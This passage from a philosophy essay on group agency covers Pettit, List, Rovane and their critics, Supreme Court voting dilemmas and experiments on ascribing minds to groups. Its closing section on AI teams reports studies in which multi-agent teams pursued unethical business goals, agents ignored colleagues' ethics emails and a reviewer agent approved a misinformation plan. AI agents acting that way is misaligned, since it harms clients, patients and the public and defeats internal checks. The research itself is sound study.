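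Pettit answers that the members form their intentions to board after the group decides and as a result of its decision, so the decision cannot consist in those intentions. Pettit adds that each person is always free to choose whether to act for the group or for themselves. Roth thinks this second point undermines the first. Someone who decides on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday does not normally ask on Saturday morning whether to go. If they reopened the question every time, even though nothing had changed, one would doubt that they had ever really decided. A group that relies on a member, Andre, to carry out its plan is in a similar position if Andre must first decide whether to cooperate.

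A large organisation can usually find someone else if Andre refuses, but a small one may not have anyone. The group also needs to do more than predict that someone will act. If a department resolves to complain to its chair and the person it chose to deliver the message forgets, the department has failed to follow through, not just made a bad forecast. Roth suggests that members must sometimes act directly on the group's decision, treating it as settling the matter just as their own earlier decisions do. Roth only sketches how this could work, and ends unconvinced that groups have minds of their own.

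The requirement may be too strict. People abandon their own plans too, and a firm's decision to open a shop seems real even though every employee could resign. But Roth is right that a group whose members reconsidered each decision before acting on it would have at most opinions, not intentions.

### Rovane on agents larger and smaller than a person

Carol Rovane accepts that groups can be agents but complains that List and Pettit do not take the idea far enough. List and Pettit hold that human beings are natural persons, who remain whole agents whatever groups they join. Rovane (2019) describes the usual examples of group agency as cases in which a group meets the condition for *individual* agency. On Rovane's view, an agent exists wherever there is a single point of view from which someone works out what would be best, all things considered. Rovane holds that people create such points of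 view by deliberating, and that one can span several bodies, since nature does not guarantee one for each body.

Rovane's example is the philosophy department at Columbia University, which had to settle its requirements for a doctorate. Some members wanted two foreign languages, some wanted examinations, and Rovane wanted nothing standard beyond the dissertation. If they had voted on each requirement, the result might have been incoherent, and the department could have told its students only that a majority had favoured it for various reasons. Instead, they set out to pool everything that anyone thought relevant and work out together what it implied. Rovane holds that some of the reasoning in her head during these meetings was the department's and not hers. The drawback is a kind of fragmentation, since her own point of view becomes somewhat smaller than her whole mental life.

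List and Pettit had already rejected a similar idea in *Group Agency*. Responding to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they called it "little short of comic" to suppose that each of us is an arena in which different identities have autonomous voices. Rovane fairly replies that this is not an argument. List and Pettit's better answer is that people can step back from a group's reasoning and refuse to serve it, as some scientists considered doing when they began to doubt the purpose of the Manhattan Project. A lawyer who spends the day reasoning from a client's interests and acting on the result does not seem to give the client part of her mind, and it is hard to see why a professor in a meeting should be different.

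Rovane's example does show a limit in how List and Pettit usually describe groups' dependence on individuals. If a department really deliberates in this way, its members' prior judgment sets do not fix its conclusion. Two departments whose members arrived with identical opinions could reach different requirements because someone in one raised a consideration that nobody raised in the other. The conclusion still depends on what individuals said and thought in the room, so it supervenes on the members' contributions. But the minutes would be a better guide to why the department requires German than a survey of its members' opinions before the meeting. Rovane admits that few large groups work like this.

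## Is an organised group an agent, or only treated as one?

A firm's rules, records and staff can do for it much of what a mind does for a person. Together they take in evidence, set the firm's aims and carry out its decisions. Whether the firm therefore has beliefs and goals depends on what beliefs and goals are.

### Beliefs as roles

Functionalism, a theory of mind, holds that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The sound of water on the window, for example, normally produces the belief that it is raining, and the discovery that a neighbour is hosing down the wall removes it. The belief, together with a wish to stay dry, leads people to pick up an umbrella. Neurons fill this role in humans, but a functionalist sees no reason why something else could not.

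A firm's sales forecast plays a similar role, since poor sales lower it and it guides hiring. It also affects the firm's other judgments. If the board accepts that sales will fall and that this would leave the warehouse half empty, one can expect it to plan for that. Pettit notes that a group that reasons this way relies on the belief that the premises support the conclusion, even though nobody has voiced that belief in its name. If a belief is whatever fills this role, the forecast is one of the firm's beliefs, even though it consists of a spreadsheet, a line in the minutes and the staff's readiness to act on them.

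In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) writes that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware". For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, something is an agent if we can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by treating it as one. List, however, regards such predictive success only as evidence of agency. On his view, a firm is an agent because it really meets his definition of agency.

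List's evidence comes from social science. Economists explain what firms do by assuming that they maximise profit, and scholars of international relations have modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. List thinks these explanations need group agents, and he takes this as a provisional reason to believe that such agents exist. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economists' picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human being does. Roth doubted that social scientists need group agents in their explanations, and other critics have since tried to show that the explanations are better without them.

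### French's internal decision structure

Philosophers looked for a corporation's mind in its organisation before anyone had described the discursive dilemma. In 1979 Peter French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), this structure consists of a chart of the organisation's positions and a set of rules for making corporate decisions. Together they combine individuals' acts and intentions into a decision of the corporation.

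Suppose five directors raise their hands at a meeting to vote for renting a shop. Under the company's rules, their vote is also the company's decision to rent it. If the five raise their hands at a dinner party, the company has decided nothing, even if they all want the shop. The structure therefore determines which human acts count as corporate ones. Pettit says that this structure corresponds broadly to what he and List call a group's organisational structure. The theorems show that the structure cannot simply pass on the members' majority opinion on every question, a constraint that French did not have.

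The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez made the most sustained objection. He argued that corporate acts always begin with members, whose intentions the corporation carries out and perhaps shapes. He later distinguished two kinds of intentionality. People have intrinsic intentionality because their beliefs and purposes exist in a conscious mind. Groups have only "as-if" intentionality, either because they behave like people or because someone, often a legislator, has declared that we should treat them as if they had intentions.

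French and Velasquez could agree on every fact about how the company came to rent the shop and still disagree about whether a belief requires a conscious mind. A functionalist can point out that people have thousands of beliefs they are not conscious of at any given moment, such as the belief that Paris is in France. Velasquez can reply that those beliefs belong to someone capable of consciousness. Examples of well-run companies won't settle which of them is right.

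### Pettit's case for group persons

Pettit goes further and claims that some groups are persons as well as agents. In 2003 he already described groups that impose reason on their collective judgments as "intentional and personal subjects". He takes a person to be an agent that can give its word and answer for it. The robot that sets bottles upright is an agent but not a person in this sense, because it cannot give its word.

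Townsend, in *Groups with minds of their own making*, traces this idea of a person to Hobbes and says that such a person can make up its mind, by checking its attitudes against the evidence and each other, and can speak for itself. Groups make up their minds through procedures such as provisional votes followed by discussion, and speak for themselves through spokespersons.

Pettit explains speaking for oneself in terms of the excuses a speaker gives up. A tenant who tells a landlord "I seem to want to stay" makes a report, and can excuse leaving later by saying either "I was wrong about what I wanted" or "I changed my mind." Saying "I intend to stay" is an avowal, which gives up the first excuse, and saying "I promise to stay" is a pledge, which gives up both. Because pledges expose the speaker to more blame, other people have more reason to rely on them.

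The members of a firm agree to be guided by its authorised voice. When that voice announces that the firm will stay on as a tenant, the announcement therefore creates the intention rather than describing an existing one. Pettit concludes that a group can never plead that it misread its own mind. A group can also pledge its intentions, such as an intention to pay the rent, because it benefits from a reputation for keeping its word and so has a reason not to change them. It cannot promise to go on believing something, such as that its sales will rise, because its beliefs have to follow the evidence.

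This account fits a board better than it fits a press officer, who may misunderstand what the board decided. Pettit answers that a spokesperson in this position must resign, apologise for the group or find some other excuse. That seems right about the firm's public obligations, but it also means that a firm can be obliged to do something it never decided to do.

The firm's word is also only as reliable as its members' readiness to act on it. Pettit requires that members go along with the group intentionally, though not necessarily willingly, unlike bees in a hive, whose individual behaviour is more or less mechanical. Someone who takes a job to avoid starving is still part of the firm, as long as they know that their work contributes to what it does.

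Townsend doubts that supervising one's own attitudes is a good account of making up one's mind. This objection applies to individual people too, and Townsend thinks a better account could also cover groups. Even if a group is a person in Pettit's sense, that does not settle what rights it has.

### Are group agents useful fictions?

Lawyers have long treated companies as if they were people, and one could understand all talk of group agents the same way. On a fictionalist view, "The bank wants its money back" is like a sentence about a character in a novel. It helps borrowers know what to expect, but nobody should conclude from it that an agent wants the money. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) contrasts this view with List and Pettit's realism.

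Pettit replies that statements about a group's attitudes are true or false, and that members have to organise themselves to make them true. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. Readers noticed, but nobody had to resolve the contradiction. But if a firm promises the same warehouse to two tenants, someone in the firm has to break a promise or find a second warehouse. People would soon stop relying on a firm that never dealt with such conflicts.

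A fictionalist can answer with the example of chess. "White's king is in check" is true or false and restricts what the players may do next, yet no real king is in danger. Similarly, a statement about what a group believes could be true and constrain its members even if the group has no mind. A firm differs from a chess king because it responds to evidence and pursues goals. But this is the functionalist argument again, so Pettit's reply will persuade only those who already accept that anything that fills the role of a belief is a belief.

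### Who repairs the inconsistency?

Pettit says that group persons are "made, not born". Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks who makes them. If a collection of people becomes an agent by noticing and repairing conflicts among its judgments, it seems the collection must already be an agent to notice anything.

Townsend illustrates the problem with a television station that asks three viewers whether it should replace one of two series with Olympic diving.

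| | Show the diving? | Drop *Game of Thrones*? | Drop *Mad Men*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Viewer B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Viewer C | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

A majority of the three viewers wants the diving, but a majority also opposes dropping each series. This may be a problem for the station, but it isn't one for the viewers, because a different pair forms the majority on each question and nobody expects the three to have a single view. The judges in the contract case disagree in the same pattern. Calling their court irrational apparently requires assuming that it is already a single thing with views of its own.

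Pettit can reply that the judges, unlike the viewers, share a purpose. Each judge intends that they decide the case together, intends to do their part because the others intend the same, and knows that all this is common knowledge. These attitudes belong to individuals, but they give each judge a reason to care whether the court's findings are consistent, since the court cannot carry out a contradictory ruling. Townsend adds that if the viewers pooled their money and bought the station, the conflict in the table would become a problem for them too.

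This explains why the judges feel pressure to be consistent. Townsend thinks the circle returns when they respond to that pressure, because adopting a new procedure looks like something the group itself must do. But people can act together without being a group agent, as the strangers on the beach did when they formed a human chain. The founders of a company can likewise sign its rules together. If each founder is consistent and they adopt only rules they all accept, the rules cannot contradict one another, so the founders need no group mind to reconcile them. The rules can then govern later decisions, including changes to the rules, which seems enough to break the circle.

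Townsend tentatively suggests that whether a group is a person depends partly on whether others recognise it as one. This is plausible for Pettit's group persons, since a promise needs someone to accept it. It is less plausible for agents in general, because a secret society can plan a robbery without outsiders knowing it exists.

Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, grants that an existing group can believe something that none of its members believes, and that its beliefs can be irrational although every member is rational, but denies that groups reason. When a university committee's findings on a candidate's research, teaching and service conflict with its vote on tenure, some member has to notice the conflict and raise it. On Szigeti's account, the conflict arose because members did not think about how their opinions would combine with their colleagues', and a reason for the committee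 to be consistent is really a reason for its members to make it so.

One could reply that when the committee's rules assign its secretary to check for contradictions, the secretary's reasoning is also the committee's, just as a director's vote is also part of the company's decision. Even without this reply, Szigeti's objection is compatible with much of List and Pettit's view. Szigeti compares conforming to rational standards without reasoning about them to what a pigeon might do, and a pigeon is an agent under List's definition. The objection counts against Pettit's further claim that groups make up their own minds.

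### Moen's case for doing without group agents

Moen (2023), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, agrees that groups need consistent positions, but argues that List and Pettit have overlooked how members behave. Their case for group agency depends on a procedure overriding what most members want. If members vote strategically on the premises, as the judges in the contract case could, the verdict follows the majority's wishes after all, and the procedure no longer gives the group a mind of its own.

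Moen thinks discussing provisional votes is no better. Members who know how the others have voted will bargain over what to revise, and the result will reflect their preferences and their expectations about one another. Moen concludes that we don't need a group mind to explain the outcome in either case, because mechanical procedures invite manipulation and flexible ones leave the decision with individuals.

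Manipulation can also make a group's beliefs look absurd. For example, a committee of three might grant tenure only for excellence in both teaching and research. Two members think a lecturer's teaching is excellent, but one of them objects to the research and votes "no" on teaching as well, to be sure of blocking tenure. The committee therefore records that the teaching falls short. An observer who treats the committee as a rational agent expects it to believe what its evidence supports, and will wonder how it missed what most of its members can see. The members' individual motives explain the result.

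Moen argues that describing groups as agents does not help us to predict or explain their behaviour. This claim is narrower than the word "eliminating" suggests, since Moen does not dispute that we may be right to hold some groups responsible for what they do. In *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory*, Moen applies the argument to legislatures, political parties and constituent assemblies, where members can also gain influence by controlling the agenda.

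Pettit replies only in a brief footnote, saying that members remain ultimately in charge and that group agency does not deprive them of power. This hardly answers Moen, whose concern is explanation. A better answer is that the motives behind a finding do not explain what follows from it. Once the committee has recorded that the lecturer's teaching falls short, the university may refuse the lecturer a teaching award or require extra training, and the officials who do so need not know why anyone voted as they did. Individuals also form beliefs out of vanity or wishful thinking, and a psychologist who uncovers such a motive has not shown that the person lacks the belief.

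Moen's argument is stronger when we want to predict a group's next decision. If members care mainly about the outcome and can guess how their colleagues will vote, their preferences will often predict the decision better than the group's past reasoning does. How many groups are like this is an empirical question. For those that are, List can't rely on the claim that we must treat them as agents to make sense of what they do.

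### Is coordination between individuals enough?

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of human evolution. Spiegel relies on the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose interdependence hypothesis explains human cooperation in two steps. About two million years ago, environmental change forced early humans to hunt together or starve, and they developed the ability to pursue a goal with a partner, each in a role that both understood. About 150,000 years ago, groups became too large for everyone to know everyone else, so people came to depend on norms that all members of a culture knew and expected one another to know.

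Tomasello contrasts this with chimpanzees that hunt monkeys. The chimpanzees coordinate their movements, but each tries to seize the prey for itself, so he thinks they have no common goal. They are like people who run to the same shelter in a storm. Tomasello describes human partners as forming a "we", which Spiegel takes as shorthand for individuals who have synchronised their intentions. Spiegel believes that nothing more happens in firms and states, and that science does not need to posit group agents.

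Spiegel concedes that it is often simpler to talk about what a group wants, but denies that simplicity shows that anything exists. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas more simply than an account of all its particles would, yet they reduce entirely to statistical mechanics. The comparison is a good one, but it does not obviously help Spiegel, because physicists who accept the reduction still say that the gas has a temperature. List and Pettit can likewise explain a firm's beliefs by what its members do and still say that the firm has those beliefs, since they never claimed that a group agent is anything more than organised individuals.

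Tomasello's evidence also comes mostly from infants and other primates, and much of it concerns partners working toward a shared goal. It may explain why the strangers on the beach could form a chain, but it does not test whether we can explain a bank's lending policy, which may outlast everyone who wrote it, without mentioning what the bank has decided.

Spiegel is more persuasive about the impossibility theorems. List and Pettit say that when majority votes conflict, the group must develop a mind of its own. Spiegel objects that one could equally say that the attempt to form a group view has failed, or relax the conditions until some rule works. List and Pettit do relax the conditions by recommending procedures that give up systematicity, and Pettit accepts that the attempt can fail. The theorems show what a group agent would have to be like, but not whether any particular collection of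 people is one.

### When a named group is not an agent

List's definition of an agent is broad enough to cover machines. He suggests that we can regard group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, in which people and procedures do the work of a computer. A driverless car and a firm both represent their surroundings, pursue goals, and have to revise their representations as new information comes in. They depend on human beings differently, because people make up a group, whereas designers and operators shape an AI system without being part of it, and it may then run with little human involvement. Meeting the definition does not show that a firm or an AI system is conscious, or that we owe it anything for its own sake, which List treats as separate questions.

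Even this thin definition excludes many named things that news reports treat as if they had opinions. One practical test is to put a new question to the group and ask what would count as its answer. If a landlord wants to know whether a firm will renew its lease, a decision by the board, or by a manager the board has put in charge of property, would count. The landlord can then ask whether anyone will act on the answer, and whether it would still stand if the people who gave it left.

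A market fails this test. When commentators say the market has rejected a government's budget, they mean that many traders sold the government's bonds, each for their own reasons. Nobody can ask the market what it would accept instead. The company that runs the stock exchange, by contrast, can answer letters and sign contracts.

An electorate between elections is not much better placed to act as an agent. Pollsters can report what most voters think of a new trade treaty, but no procedure makes that majority opinion the electorate's position, and no official has the job of acting on it. On polling day the voters decide together only the question on the ballot. If their choice conflicts with one they made in an earlier referendum, they cannot meet to resolve the conflict, so that task falls to the government or parliament.

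A deadlocked board is a harder case because it has procedures but they have stopped working. Pettit says that if no member will revise a vote to remove an inconsistency, the members "fail as a purported group" and may have to dissolve it. A tie need not have this effect. If the company's rules treat a tied vote as a refusal, a board that splits two to two on renewing the lease has refused to renew it. If the rules don't cover ties, the firm has no view on the lease, although it may still pay its staff and honour its contracts under decisions it made before the deadlock. It remains an agent in those matters as long as its employees keep carrying out the old decisions and no new one is needed.

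## What do courts, experiments and teams of AI agents show?

The US Supreme Court publishes how each justice voted and why, so it is a good place to look for discursive dilemmas in real decisions.

### Dilemmas on the Supreme Court

The political scientist Matthew Hitt made the most systematic search for these dilemmas, in a 2014 dissertation on decisions from 1946 to 2010. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, Hitt looked for cases in which no opinion had majority support and which either raised several legal issues or did not divide the justices neatly between left and right on the outcome. Hitt found 155 such decisions and judged 146 of them to be dilemmas, a little over two a year from a court that typically decided around a hundred cases annually.

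The true number is probably higher, because a later search for one kind of dilemma found several cases from the same period that were apparently not on Hitt's list. Even so, the rate is low compared with what List's probability models allow. According to *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (Bonnefon, 2011), the models give groups of 11 to 31 people a 20% to 90% chance of a dilemma, depending on how opinions are spread, with the highest figures when hardly anyone rejects both premises. But the models assume independent opinions, whereas justices try to agree on an opinion that five of them can sign. Many cases are also decided on a single issue, so a dilemma cannot arise.

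The standard example is *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949). The Constitution lets federal courts hear suits between citizens of different states. Congress had passed a law allowing residents of the District of Columbia, which is not a state, to bring such suits too. When an insurance company from the District sued a Virginia company, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the law was valid. It could be valid for either of two reasons.

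| | Justices | Can Congress add to the Constitution's list of suits? | Does the District count as a state? | Is the law valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Jackson's opinion | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Justice Rutledge's opinion | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dissents | 4 | No | No | No |
| Majority | | No (6 to 3) | No (7 to 2) | Yes (5 to 4) |

The Court upheld the law, although most of its members rejected each argument for doing so. The votes have the same structure as Kornhauser and Sager's example of the convicted defendant who appeals on two grounds.

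The legal scholars David Post and Steven Salop observed in 1992 that some later courts had followed the votes on the issues in the decision, while others had followed its outcome. Richard Primus, another legal scholar, wrote in 2010 that a resident of the District can still sue people from Maryland in federal court under the decision, though there is no clear explanation of why.

A similar conflict can arise over whether to follow a precedent. *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Friedman and Weymark, 2021) separates three questions: whether the precedent is good law, whether it applies to the case, and whether the Court should uphold it. One majority can think the precedent is good law and another can think it applies, while too few justices think both for the Court to uphold it.

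### How later courts cite divided decisions

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses citations to test List and Pettit's claim that a group's judgments are not readily reducible to its members' judgments. The manuscript names no author or date, and no journal seems to have published it. EconPapers lists the website it appears on as the homepage of the economist Daniel Li Chen, who may only be hosting it. It dates from August 2025 or later, because the researchers classified citations with GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month.

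The researchers wanted cases in which a majority shared a rationale but disagreed about what supported it. One case in their sample was *McDonald v. Chicago* (2010), in which five justices held that the right to bear arms binds the states as well as the federal government. Four of them derived this from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The fifth, Clarence Thomas, derived it from a different clause, on the privileges or immunities of citizens. Neither argument for the holding therefore had a majority.

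The researchers reasoned that if the Court has a rational mind of its own, it must have coherent grounds for what it holds. Later courts should then treat the shared holding and the premise it rests on as equally authoritative. If the Court's views are only those of its majority, later courts should give the holding more weight than the premise.

Only five of Hitt's 146 cases had a shared rationale of this kind. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to look for more and checked its 24 suggestions by hand, which brought the total to 16. They left out two recent cases that lacked citation data. For the remaining 14, GPT-5 classified each later citation as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers scored each holding and premise by averaging its positive and negative citations. They then compared the majority's holding with the premise in the plurality opinion, which announced the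 Court's judgment, and with the premise in the concurrence, which reached the same result by different reasoning.

| Majority holding compared with | Plurality's premise | Concurrence's premise |
|---|---|---|
| Scored higher | 9 cases | 11 cases |
| Scored lower | 3 cases | 2 cases |
| Scored the same | 2 cases | 1 case |
| Median difference | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.039 | 0.009 |

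The researchers conclude that lawyers treat the majority's decision as the Court's, and that the Court's dilemmas give no reason to believe in a group mind.

This is thin evidence for a broad conclusion. The comparison with the plurality's premise matters most, because the plurality speaks for the Court in announcing the result. If a positive citation counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, a difference of 0.034 means the share of positive citations was less than two percentage points higher. The p-value of 0.039 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, and a simpler one-sided test that counts only which side scored higher gives 0.073. The majority's holding scored higher than both premises in only 7 of the 14 cases. In *Shady Grove v. Allstate*, the plurality's premise beat the holding by 0.200, a larger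 gap than any in the opposite direction. The researchers also report no human check of GPT-5's classifications.

What citations measure is also unclear. Hitt (2016), in *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy*, warns that citations in Supreme Court opinions capture a precedent's general relevance better than its legal authority. Separating positive from negative citations helps, but it still shows how later judges treated a decision, not what the Court believed when it made it.

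Those judges were also following a Supreme Court rule. When no opinion has a majority, lower courts must look for the narrowest ground that the justices on the winning side share. A judge who follows this rule will rely on the shared holding more than on the disputed premises, whatever that judge thinks about group minds. The rule still leaves plenty of room for disagreement. *Plurality Decisions and the Ambiguity of Precedential Authority* (2022) gives the example of a question of federal sentencing law that remained confused until the Court returned to it in *Hughes v. United States* (2018).

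The most serious problem is that List and Pettit's theory doesn't predict equal authority. On their view, what a group believes depends on its procedure, and the Supreme Court uses a conclusion-based procedure to decide who wins. In *McDonald*, the Court could hold that the right binds the states without taking a view on which clause makes it binding. Later courts would then give the holding more weight than either premise, which is what the researchers found. Their result suggests that majority votes are a good guide to this court's views, as one would expect of a court that votes on outcomes, but it is little evidence about groups that use the premise-based procedure.

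### Does a court have to repair its contradictions?

Someone might object that this defence saves the theory by giving up its best example. List and Pettit say that a group agent must keep its judgments reasonably consistent. If the Supreme Court upholds a law while rejecting every argument for it, and does not then resolve the inconsistency, perhaps it was never a group agent by their standard.

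Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, think that courts can tolerate such conflicts because they speak in two ways at once. The vote on the outcome settles the dispute between the parties. Lawyers use the votes on the issues to work out what the law will be in later cases, and in Canada even a dissenting judge's opinion can help form a majority on an issue. In *R. v. Tutton* (1989), three of the nine Canadian judges who heard the case took no part in the judgment, and the other six split evenly on the outcome. Lawyers still cite the case for its discussion of criminal intent. A legislature has no equivalent, since failed amendments don't become part of the law.

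Rich and Knowlton accept that the conflict remains in a formal sense, but consider it less damaging for a court because both sets of votes have a use. They conclude that courts probably are group agents, though unusual ones. Using both sets of votes works well when the outcome matters only to the parties, but less well for *Tidewater*, because the next plaintiff from the District raises the same question. A lower court then has to choose between the outcome, which lets the suit go ahead, and the votes on the issues, which imply that it cannot.

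The Court may also do more to avoid contradictions than individual cases suggest. In *Inconsistency and Indecision in the United States Supreme Court*, Hitt found that judgments without majority-backed reasons became much less common after institutional changes that the justices had lobbied for. The Court also took fewer cases. In Hitt's view, it used to put settling disputes first but now prioritizes consistent doctrine, which leaves more legal questions unanswered. This shift, which took decades, resembles the method of shrinking the agenda.

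*Hughes* shows a more direct repair. Seven years earlier, the Court had split on the sentencing question, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor alone in taking a middle position. In *Hughes* she wrote that she still found her earlier reasoning the most convincing, but joined the majority to make the law clear and stable. This is close to the feedback procedure that Pettit describes. Although an individualist can fairly say that one judge's wish for clear law explains what happened, she wanted the Court as a whole to have one answer and set aside her own to achieve that.

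By List and Pettit's standard, then, the Supreme Court looks like an agent with lapses. Pettit also expects a group agent to make commitments and honour them, and the Court generally does. It is weaker at reasoning from one decision to the next. If Congress opened the federal courts to another kind of plaintiff, no one could tell from *Tidewater* whether the new law was valid.

A similar problem arises in Alexander and Morley's (2021) study of how a powerful international regulatory board reaches its judgments. Their paper, *Accounting for groups*, shows that groups can violate each of the conditions in List and Pettit's theorem in ways that individual behaviour readily explains, and suggests that some apparent group agents are reducible after all. But the theorem already implies that any group with complete and consistent judgments must violate at least one of the other conditions. The important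 issue is whether outsiders could have predicted the board's position from its members' opinions on the same question, without knowing how the board deliberated.

### Which procedure do people prefer?

Kornhauser and Sager's metavote would help judges only if people have views about methods that don't simply follow from the result they want.

In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), Bonnefon asked 1,092 people about a company whose seven administrators must decide whether to move an employee to a new post. The post requires someone young and trilingual. Four administrators think the employee is young and four think the employee is trilingual, but only two think the employee is both. Participants said whether the administrators should vote on the whole profile or on each criterion separately. Some participants read that everybody wanted the post,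 and others that nobody did. For some, Bonnefon also replaced "trilingual" with long experience managing teams, which young people seldom have.

| | Prefer voting on each criterion: young and trilingual | Prefer voting on each criterion: young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants the post | 35% | 42% |
| Everybody wants the post | 50% | 52% |

Voting on each criterion gives the employee the post, and people liked this method more when the post was desirable. They also liked it somewhat more when the two criteria rarely occur together, perhaps because waiting for a candidate who clearly met both seemed unrealistic. But simplicity had a much larger effect than either factor. Most people found a single vote on the whole profile simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it.

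A follow-up study, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009), tested whether the same person would switch methods. In the first experiment, 260 people saw seven experts' opinions on whether an employee was competent and motivated. Again, four experts saw each quality in the employee, but only two saw both. Asked for the overall verdict, 61% of participants followed the separate majorities and called the employee competent and motivated. After two unrelated tasks, the same people saw the same pattern of votes with the labels changed to "incompetent" and "unmotivated", and only 45% followed the separate majorities.

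In the second experiment, 244 other people judged whether an employee was competent *or* motivated. This reversed the effect of the two methods, because separate votes now led to rejection. Preferences also reversed, with 57% following the vote on the whole description when the labels were positive and 44% when they were negative. Participants always saw the positive version first, so the order may have influenced the results.

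Bonnefon suggests that people choose the method that avoids the mistake they fear most. Whether the question is if someone is competent or if they are incompetent, wrongly judging them incompetent seems worse than wrongly judging them competent. Choosing this way would be sensible, like the university's choice between methods for granting tenure, but the experiments can't show whether people do it deliberately. In pilot studies, many participants could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly even when Bonnefon told them to use it.

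These results count against the metavote. If wording alone can move a majority from one method to the other, judges who care about the outcome may repeat their disagreement when they vote on the method. A group would do better to choose its procedure before it knows which side the procedure will favour. There is also some evidence that people are happier with the premise-based approach once they have used it. In mock-jury studies that Bonnefon reviews, groups that discussed the facts before committing to a verdict worked more carefully and were more satisfied, and even members who disagreed with the final decision found it more acceptable.

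### Do people think companies have minds?

People readily say that a company believes or wants something. Psychologists have tried to find out whether they mean it literally.

Early experiments by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) suggested that people would ascribe thoughts to a fictional company, Acme Corporation, but not feelings or other conscious states. One explanation is that people think feelings require a biological body. Sytsma and Machery object that a company differs from a person in how it functions as well as in what it is made of, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the result.

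*Thinking things and feeling things* (Phelan, Arico and Nichols, 2013) re-examines the experiments behind this supposed divide between thoughts and feelings. In *The Analytic Functionalists Were Probably Right*, Phelan explains that the evidence counts only if people are ascribing thoughts to the company over and above its members. He, Arico and Nichols dispute that they are. "Acme believes that sales will rise" may be shorthand for what its managers believe. An earlier experiment found that people use this kind of shorthand. They tend to agree that a fraternity got drunk if every member got drunk in their role as a member, although an organisation cannot drink.

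That result fits Quinton's view, but it doesn't hold for every sentence about groups. The 2014 experiments in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* found that people sometimes ascribe a mental state to a group while declining to ascribe it to any member. In such cases, the sentence about the group can't be a summary of what its members think.

How organised a group seems also affects how people judge its ability to think and plan. In one experiment from 2019, *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, participants rated this ability in a company and in its members. They rated the company higher than its members when it was described as tightly knit, and the members higher when it was described as loosely knit. Both differences were large (partial η² of 0.38 and 0.59, roughly the share of variation each explains after other effects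 are accounted for).

Ordinary speakers therefore distinguish organised groups from mere collections of people, roughly as List does. This supports the claim that people normally think in terms of group agents. It can't show that group agents exist, since people also readily say that a car doesn't want to start.

### Teams of AI agents

Companies now build teams from several copies of an AI model, giving each copy a role and letting the copies exchange messages. Such a team can behave differently from a single copy working alone.

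*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. In ten of them, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The scenarios came from enforcement actions by US agencies, such as one against a lender that had increased its profits through discrimination. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender that could attract more views by spreading misinformation and a hospital system that could save money by missing cases of sepsis. Shen and colleagues call an output "aligned" if it follows the published guidelines on which Anthropic trains its Claude models.

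With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Working as a team raised the business score on the consultancy tasks by 0.55 and lowered the ethics score by 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, but about 78% of it remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Another AI model graded the proposals, so the researchers also had 74 of them rated by people who didn't know which came from teams. These raters gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

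Transcripts suggest two reasons. First, a manager agent divided the work into narrow parts, and agents working on financial projections or web searches did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Second, when other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them.

The effect depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost vanished in the consultancy and hospital tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for GPT-4.1, whose single agents already scored low on ethics. Teams of GPT-5-Mini were less effective than single agents, partly because they could not send emails in the right format. All these models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

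An earlier experiment found a similar shift in moral judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six language models dilemmas about directly harming one person to help several others. All six rated the harm as more acceptable after discussing it in pairs or threes than when they reasoned alone. Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because people in groups pay more attention to the consequences, whereas the models seem to have either given less weight to moral rules or become more impartial.

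In both experiments, a team of AI agents behaved differently from the same model working alone because of how the agents divided the work and influenced one another. Neither experiment showed a discursive dilemma, since the agents did not vote on connected propositions and no rule turned their consistent judgments into an inconsistent result.

The consultancy somewhat resembles a court that leaves each premise to a specialist, since each agent handled one part and the result could be a plan that no agent would have proposed alone. But such a court considers every premise, while in the consultancy often no one had the job of judging whether the plan was acceptable. Adding a reviewer did not reliably help. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a more balanced algorithm approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation, without mentioning the conflict.

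## What counts as a group's consent?

A group's view matters most to outsiders when they need its permission. For example, it would be wrong for a company to build on a village's land, or for an army to cross a state's territory, without the group's consent.

### What consent changes

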